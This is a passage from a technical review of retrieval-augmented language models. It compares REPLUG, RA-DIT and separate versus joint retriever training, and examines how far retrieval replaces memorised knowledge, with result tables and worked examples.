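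DRAGON+ helps mostly on tasks that ask for single facts. It adds 22.9 points on Zero-Shot RE and 15.8 on T-REx, but only 0.5 on Natural Questions and none on TriviaQA. LSR also had less room to improve DRAGON+, which was already a good retriever. It might have added more to Contriever on these tasks, but the team did not test that.

Lin and colleagues also tried repeating the two training steps. They had first trained the retriever on scores from the original LLaMA, so they retrained it on scores from the tuned model, or retrained the model on passages from the tuned retriever. One or two such rounds brought no further gain. If the benefit came mainly from the model and retriever adapting to each other, these rounds should have brought at least some improvement. The results fit a simpler explanation, that a better retriever finds more useful text and instruction tuning makes the model better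 at answering when it has no examples to copy.

### Separate or joint training

Lin and colleagues did not train the same model and retriever jointly, so their results can't show whether separate training works less well than joint training. Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They paired two small retrievers with two language models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and tuned each of the four systems on HotpotQA and on PopQA, a set of questions about people and things, many of them obscure. Each system retrieved five passages from Wikipedia and put them in a single prompt.

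In the independent version, the retriever learned from questions paired with passages people had marked as relevant, and the language model learned from passages the untuned retriever had found. The joint versions used the two training methods from the original RAG paper, which update both parts at once. A two-phase version trained the language model first, then the retriever to suit it. The table gives exact-match scores averaged over the four systems, with training times on a machine with eight A10 graphics processors.

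| Training | HotpotQA | Hours | PopQA | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | 0 | 12.6 | 0 |
| Retriever only | 11.1 | 3.5 | 18.2 | 0.4 |
| Language model only | 28.4 | 23.8 | 32.1 | 2.9 |
| Both, independently | 29.3 | 27.4 | 40.6 | 3.2 |
| Both, in two phases | 30.0 | 61.0 | 41.0 | 9.4 |
| Both, jointly (RAG-Sequence) | 29.1 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 7.9 |
| Both, jointly (RAG-Token) | 29.5 | 49.3 | 41.6 | 8.0 |

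All four ways of training both the model and the retriever scored within a point of each other on each dataset, and independent training took a little over half as long as joint training on HotpotQA. Lawton and colleagues recommend independent training whenever the training data include marked passages. When the data don't include them, they recommend joint training if suitable learning rates (the settings that control how far each step moves the weights) are already known, and two-phase training if a search is needed to find them.

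These results support RA-DIT's decision to train the two parts separately, but the methods tested only loosely match RA-DIT's. RA-DIT needs no marked passages because its retriever learns from the language model's probabilities. In that respect it is closer to the two-phase version, which was the slowest. RA-DIT saves some of that time by scoring the passages once in advance, which Lawton and colleagues did not test. Their comparison may also slightly disadvantage both joint and independent training. They took the learning rates for joint training from the two-phase runs, and they trained the independent retriever in batches of only eight, which they suspect held it back.

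Tuning the retriever mattered much more on PopQA than in RA-DIT. It added 8.5 points on top of a tuned language model, compared with 0.9 on HotpotQA. When Izacard and colleagues kept Atlas's retriever fixed while tuning on 64 examples, the average over three tasks fell by 4.6 points. In both cases the retriever was trained on the same kind of questions it was tested on, whereas RA-DIT's was tested on tasks outside its training data. Retriever tuning may therefore help someone with one particular use in mind more than RA-DIT's 0.6-point gain suggests.

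*Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation* (2025) presents a joint training method that improved both retrieval and answers over the original RAG. It also found that an earlier joint method, VRAG, retrieved better than RAG on two datasets but gave worse answers, so training the parts together does not guarantee that they work well together. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem* (2026), a language model trained together with a reranker, which reorders the retrieved passages, beat two versions with individual training on all four datasets. However, one version had only its language model trained and the other apparently only its reranker, so the experiment does not show that joint training beats training both parts separately and then combining them.

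## Do models with retrieval rely less on what they have memorised?

REPLUG and RA-DIT both raise scores, but a higher score doesn't show that a model depends less on its parametric memory. In the 2023 talk, Yih hoped that a small core model could leave most facts to an outside store. That would require retrieval to supply facts the model lacks, a smaller model with retrieval to match a larger one, and the model to follow the passage when it contradicts what the weights hold. There is good evidence that passages supply facts. Retrieval makes up for size on simple factual questions but much less on harder ones. Models follow passages only some of the time, and RA-DIT trains its model to fall back on memory.

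### Missing facts and forgotten ones

Shi and colleagues examined by hand the texts that REPLUG had made easier to predict, and found that retrieval helped most with rare names. In their example, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters predicts a text that mentions the Chinese poet Li Bai. Adding a retrieved passage cut perplexity by 11% on the whole continuation and by 15% on the name. This is a single chosen example, and the 15% drop makes the name's tokens only about 18% more probable on average.

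The RA-DIT experiments provide better evidence. With five worked examples in the prompt, the untuned LLaMA 65B scored 36.0% on Zero-Shot RE without retrieval and 63.7% with it. On T-REx, retrieval raised its score from 52.3% to 71.9%. Both tasks require single facts as answers, and the worked examples already showed the model the answer format, so most of the gain probably came from the content of the retrieved passages.

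A model that fails to give a fact may still have stored it. Calderon and colleagues tested storage by giving the model the text leading up to a fact, which averaged 116 words and never contained the answer. By this test, Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Among stored facts, it could answer direct questions about 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Letting it reason first added 11.3 percentage points for popular facts and 20.1 for rare ones.

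The text leading up to a fact resembles a retrieved passage that is on topic but doesn't contain the answer. Retrieval may therefore sometimes help a model recall a fact it already holds. This is a conjecture, because Calderon and colleagues didn't test retrieval. It does fit one observation about RAG, which could finish a Hemingway title from memory once a passage had prompted it to produce the beginning.

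This explanation also fits large models better than small ones. Gemma 3, an open Google model, failed to store 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. A small core model of the kind Yih wanted would lack many of these facts, so the retrieved passages would have to contain the answers.

### How far retrieval replaces size

Retrieval helped small and large models by similar amounts when Shi and colleagues tested REPLUG on Wikipedia text with OPT, a family of open models from Meta. It improved perplexity by 6.9% for the version with 125 million parameters and by 5.6% for the version with 66 billion, so the ratio between the two models' perplexities shrank by only about 1.4%. If retrieval mainly filled gaps in memory, one would expect it to help the small model far more.

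In the best case on the Pile, retrieval improved the prediction of general text about as much as a fivefold increase in parameters. With REPLUG and the tuned retriever, the 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 scored 0.88 bits per byte, the same as the 6.7-billion-parameter version without retrieval. The 6.7-billion version with retrieval scored 0.82, still worse than the 0.80 that the 175-billion version scored without it.

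Retrieval does more to make up for a model's smaller size on factual questions. Lin and colleagues found that their tuned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, given more than one passage, beat the plain 65-billion-parameter model on several tasks. On Zero-Shot RE and T-REx, retrieval brought small models close to large ones. The larger models still did clearly better on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts, and on Wizard of Wikipedia, which tests informed conversation. Some of the 7B model's wins may come more from instruction tuning than from retrieval, because the plain 65B model does very badly on some tasks when the prompt has no examples.

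More recent results also suggest that size still matters when questions require several facts. Dong, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, the slides for a tutorial at the KDD data-mining conference in August 2026, give results for a method called QuCo-RAG on 2WikiMultihopQA. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 32.7%, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 50.0% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%. The Qwen model narrowly beat GPT-5 using its own built-in web search, which scored 48.3%. Better retrieval can therefore outweigh a better model, but the better model still wins when both have the same retrieval. (The three models differ in more than size, so this isn't a clean test.)

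The slides still rely on Atlas and RETRO, from 2022 and 2021, for the general claim that small models with retrieval beat giant ones. In those comparisons, only the small model had retrieval. They show that retrieval can reduce the number of parameters a model needs, but a developer today can give the large model a search tool too.

### When passage and memory disagree

Lin and colleagues tested whether the model follows its datastore by swapping one copy of Wikipedia for another. On Natural Questions, the untuned LLaMA 65B scored 42.6% with the 2018 copy and 41.8% with the 2021 copy. They attribute the difference to the 2018 copy being closer in date to the questions, and conclude that the model follows whichever datastore it is given. But the difference is at most 20 questions, which is weak evidence for that conclusion. The T-REx score was also lower with the 2018 copy, at 59.8% compared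 with 73.3%, but that copy may simply have lacked the right passages. Since the team used the untuned model, the experiment doesn't show the effect of RA-DIT's training.

In the same experiment, LLaMA scored 46.2% on T-REx and 30.3% on Zero-Shot RE when the datastore held only web pages from Common Crawl. Both scores were about six points lower than without retrieval. Unhelpful passages apparently caused the model to miss questions it could have answered from memory.

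Average scores like these can't show when a model uses passages and when it uses memory, a question Shi and colleagues left open. Altering the passages tests this more directly. NQ-Swap takes questions from Natural Questions and replaces the correct answer in the passage with a different one, so that the passage contradicts what the model probably learned in training. According to the tutorial slides, Llama 3 8B gave the passage's answer only 47.8% of the time.

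The slides present a method called CoCoA that raised this to 79.2% without further training. It computes the model's prediction for each token with and without the passage and combines the two:

p ∝ p_with^λ × p_without^(1−λ)

The weight λ rises when the two predictions conflict and the passage makes the model more certain. The model could therefore use the passage far more often than with ordinary generation, though it should do so only when the passage is right.

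### RA-DIT's safety net

RA-DIT trains the model to give the same target answer even when the retrieved passage doesn't support it. In those cases, the model can do well only by using what it has stored or by guessing. Lin and colleagues intend this, and call the model's parametric knowledge a "safety net" for when the retriever makes mistakes. This reliance on stored knowledge is hard to reconcile with the idea of a small core model, because a model that stores few facts has little to fall back on.

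The team ran eight commonsense tests, without retrieval or worked examples, to check that tuning had not damaged the model's memory and reasoning. RA-DIT beat the original LLaMA on seven. The score rose from 56.0% to 60.5% on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, but fell from 60.2% to 58.8% on OpenBookQA. These tests are weak evidence about stored facts, because many of them are about everyday reasoning, one includes the relevant text in the prompt, and the training data contained other commonsense questions.

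The factual tasks are a better check. With five examples but no passages, the tuned model scored 35.2% on Zero-Shot RE and 52.9% on T-REx, almost the same as the original model's 36.0% and 52.3%. It seems to have kept the facts it had memorised. Without passages or examples, it scored 30.9% on Zero-Shot RE, compared with 19.0% for the model that had ordinary instruction tuning. Training with retrieved passages seems to have made the model more likely to answer from memory.

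Two questions from HotpotQA show how this works. One asks when the band that made the guitarist Charlotte Hatherley famous was formed. The band is Ash, and the answer is 1992. The other asks how many people lived in the coastal town at the end of Australia's Oxley Highway in June 2016, and the answer is 45,698. The table covers the top three of ten passages for each question, with the probability each model gave its answer in brackets.

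| Question | Content of the passage | Weight | Tuned with passages | Ordinary tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatherley | Her first Ash concert, in 1997 | 0.27 | 1992 (0.31) | 1997 (0.36) |
| Hatherley | A fan of Ash since the early 1990s | 0.21 | 1992 (0.63) | 1992 (0.38) |
| Hatherley | Her career, including Ash | 0.13 | 1992 (0.58) | I don't know (0.49) |
| Oxley | A motorway in Queensland | 0.25 | 10,000 (0.0007) | I don't know (0.54) |
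| Oxley | The town, with the right figure | 0.15 | 45,698 (0.84) | 45,698 (0.68) |
| Oxley | More than 76,000 people in the area | 0.12 | 76,000 (0.008) | 76,000 (0.39) |

None of the three Hatherley passages gives the year 1992. The ordinarily tuned model takes 1997 from the first passage, and that answer has the highest weighted average, at 0.27 × 0.36 = 0.10 against 0.08 for 1992. The model tuned with passages answers 1992 every time, for a total of 0.29. The passages helped by naming the band, but the year most likely came from what the model had memorised. A user who checked these three passages would find no support for the correct answer, which counts against the claim that retrieval makes answers traceable.

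In the Oxley example, the correct answer comes from a passage. The ordinarily tuned model finds it too, but its "I don't know" on the first passage outweighs the correct answer (0.14 against 0.10) and becomes the final answer. The model tuned with passages answers "10,000" on the first passage, with too little probability to affect the average. But someone who gave it only that passage would get a wrong number, while the other model would answer "I don't know". Both models had learned to give that answer from a dataset with unanswerable questions, and training on unhelpful passages seems to have partly undone this.

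Lin and colleagues picked these examples from cases where their model was right and the other was wrong, so the examples don't show how often either behaviour occurs. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, measured how often retrieval does harm. They took 500 questions from each of three datasets and tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 5 to 100 Wikipedia passages in a single prompt. One of their measures, the no-degradation rate, is the share of cases where a model's answer with retrieval is at least as good as its answer without it.

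Every model scored above 80% on this measure, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. The measure is generous because a question also passes if the model gets it wrong both with and without retrieval. Mistral Large lost correct answers on about 14% of the questions and did worse with retrieval than without. If a model can answer 70% of the questions from memory, losing 14% of the total means losing a fifth of those correct answers.

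Larger models were sometimes less robust than smaller ones, which Cao and colleagues attribute to larger models having more correct answers to lose. The tutorial slides cite 2026 research that found larger models also more often override a correct passage with a wrong memory. When Cao and colleagues had the model draft an answer from memory before reading the passages, it became more robust, but this appeared to limit how much it could gain from retrieval.

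### From fixed retrieval to deciding when to search

Yih continued to argue for an external datastore after RA-DIT. He was last author of a position paper, *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (2024), in which Asai, Zhong and colleagues argue that models with retrieval should replace models that rely on their weights alone. They repeat the advantages from Yih's 2023 talk and also expect fewer errors on rare facts. They add that a private or copyrighted text can be deleted from a datastore, whereas its influence is hard to remove from a trained model.

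Asai and colleagues describe three obstacles to retrieval. Retrievers look for text that resembles the question, which helps little with reasoning. Models that were already trained before passages were added to their prompts are easily distracted and prone to statements the passages don't support. Searching billions of vectors can take hundreds of graphics processors, so moving knowledge out of the weights shifts some of the computing to the search. Asai and colleagues think retrieval has spread slowly partly because developers combine already trained retrievers with already trained models, as REPLUG does in its basic form. They call for a broader definition of relevance, architectures that connect the retriever and the model more closely, and large-scale joint training.

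*Memory Layers at Scale* (2024), by Vincent-Pierre Berges, Yih and others, instead enlarges the memory inside the model rather than moving it outside.

The slides for the 2026 tutorial describe closed-book answering, where a model relies on memory, as "less successful" and open-book answering, where it uses retrieval, as the "dominant solution". *From Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) to Agentic Deep Research*, the companion paper by Dong, Sharma and colleagues, lists Yih as a contributor but not as a presenter.

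However, adding search results alone is not enough. On CRAG, a benchmark of more than 4,400 questions, GPT-4 Turbo alone got 34% right and 14% wrong, and gave no answer to most of the rest. With web search results, it got 36% right and 28% wrong. As with the Oxley guess, the passages seem to have turned many refusals into wrong answers. The best system's score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, rose from about 50% in 2024 to 93% in 2026.

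Dong and colleagues also report that the relevance of a passage is only weakly linked to the quality of the answer, and that what counts is how informative it is. This supports the premise of LSR, which rewards passages for helping the model's prediction and not for resembling the question. The slides describe a newer method, InfoGain-RAG, that scores a passage d for a question x with correct answer y in nearly the same way:

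gain = p(y | x, d) − p(y | x)

Using this gain in LSR's formula would not change the training targets, because subtracting the same number from every passage's score leaves their relative weights unchanged. But the gain shows whether a passage is better than using no passage. LSR only compares passages with each other, so even if all of them do harm, it still trains the retriever to favour the least harmful one.

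InfoGain-RAG trains a small model to predict the gain, then uses its predictions to reorder and filter passages. With Qwen2.5-72B on Natural Questions, this raised accuracy from 40.3% to 58.1%, compared with 53.9% for a reranker about 20 times as large. The training scores came from a 7-billion-parameter model, which fits REPLUG's earlier evidence that one model's scores can improve retrieval for another.

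REPLUG and RA-DIT retrieve passages before the model answers, whether or not it needs them. Many newer systems first decide whether to search. QuCo-RAG checks how often the names in a question appear in the model's training data and searches if they are rare. ConfRAG, from Meta, trains the model to signal when it is unsure and searches only then. Dong and colleagues see a trend towards letting a single model decide when to search. Their companion paper covers research agents that search repeatedly for minutes or hours before writing a report.

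A system that decides when to look something up needs a good estimate of what is in its own memory, but according to the slides, models can be confidently wrong. Parametric memory therefore still matters in these systems, both as a source of answers and as the basis for that decision.

Yih's work has since moved towards agents. On a personal website, Yih describes current research on how groups of AI agents with memory could carry out research automatically. Yih is especially interested in recursive self-improvement, in which systems learn from their experiments and get better at choosing and pursuing the next question. This work covers both memory within language models and memory shared between agents, which would coordinate through lasting records of what they have tried. Unlike REPLUG and RA-DIT, which only read from their datastores, these agents would also write to theirs.
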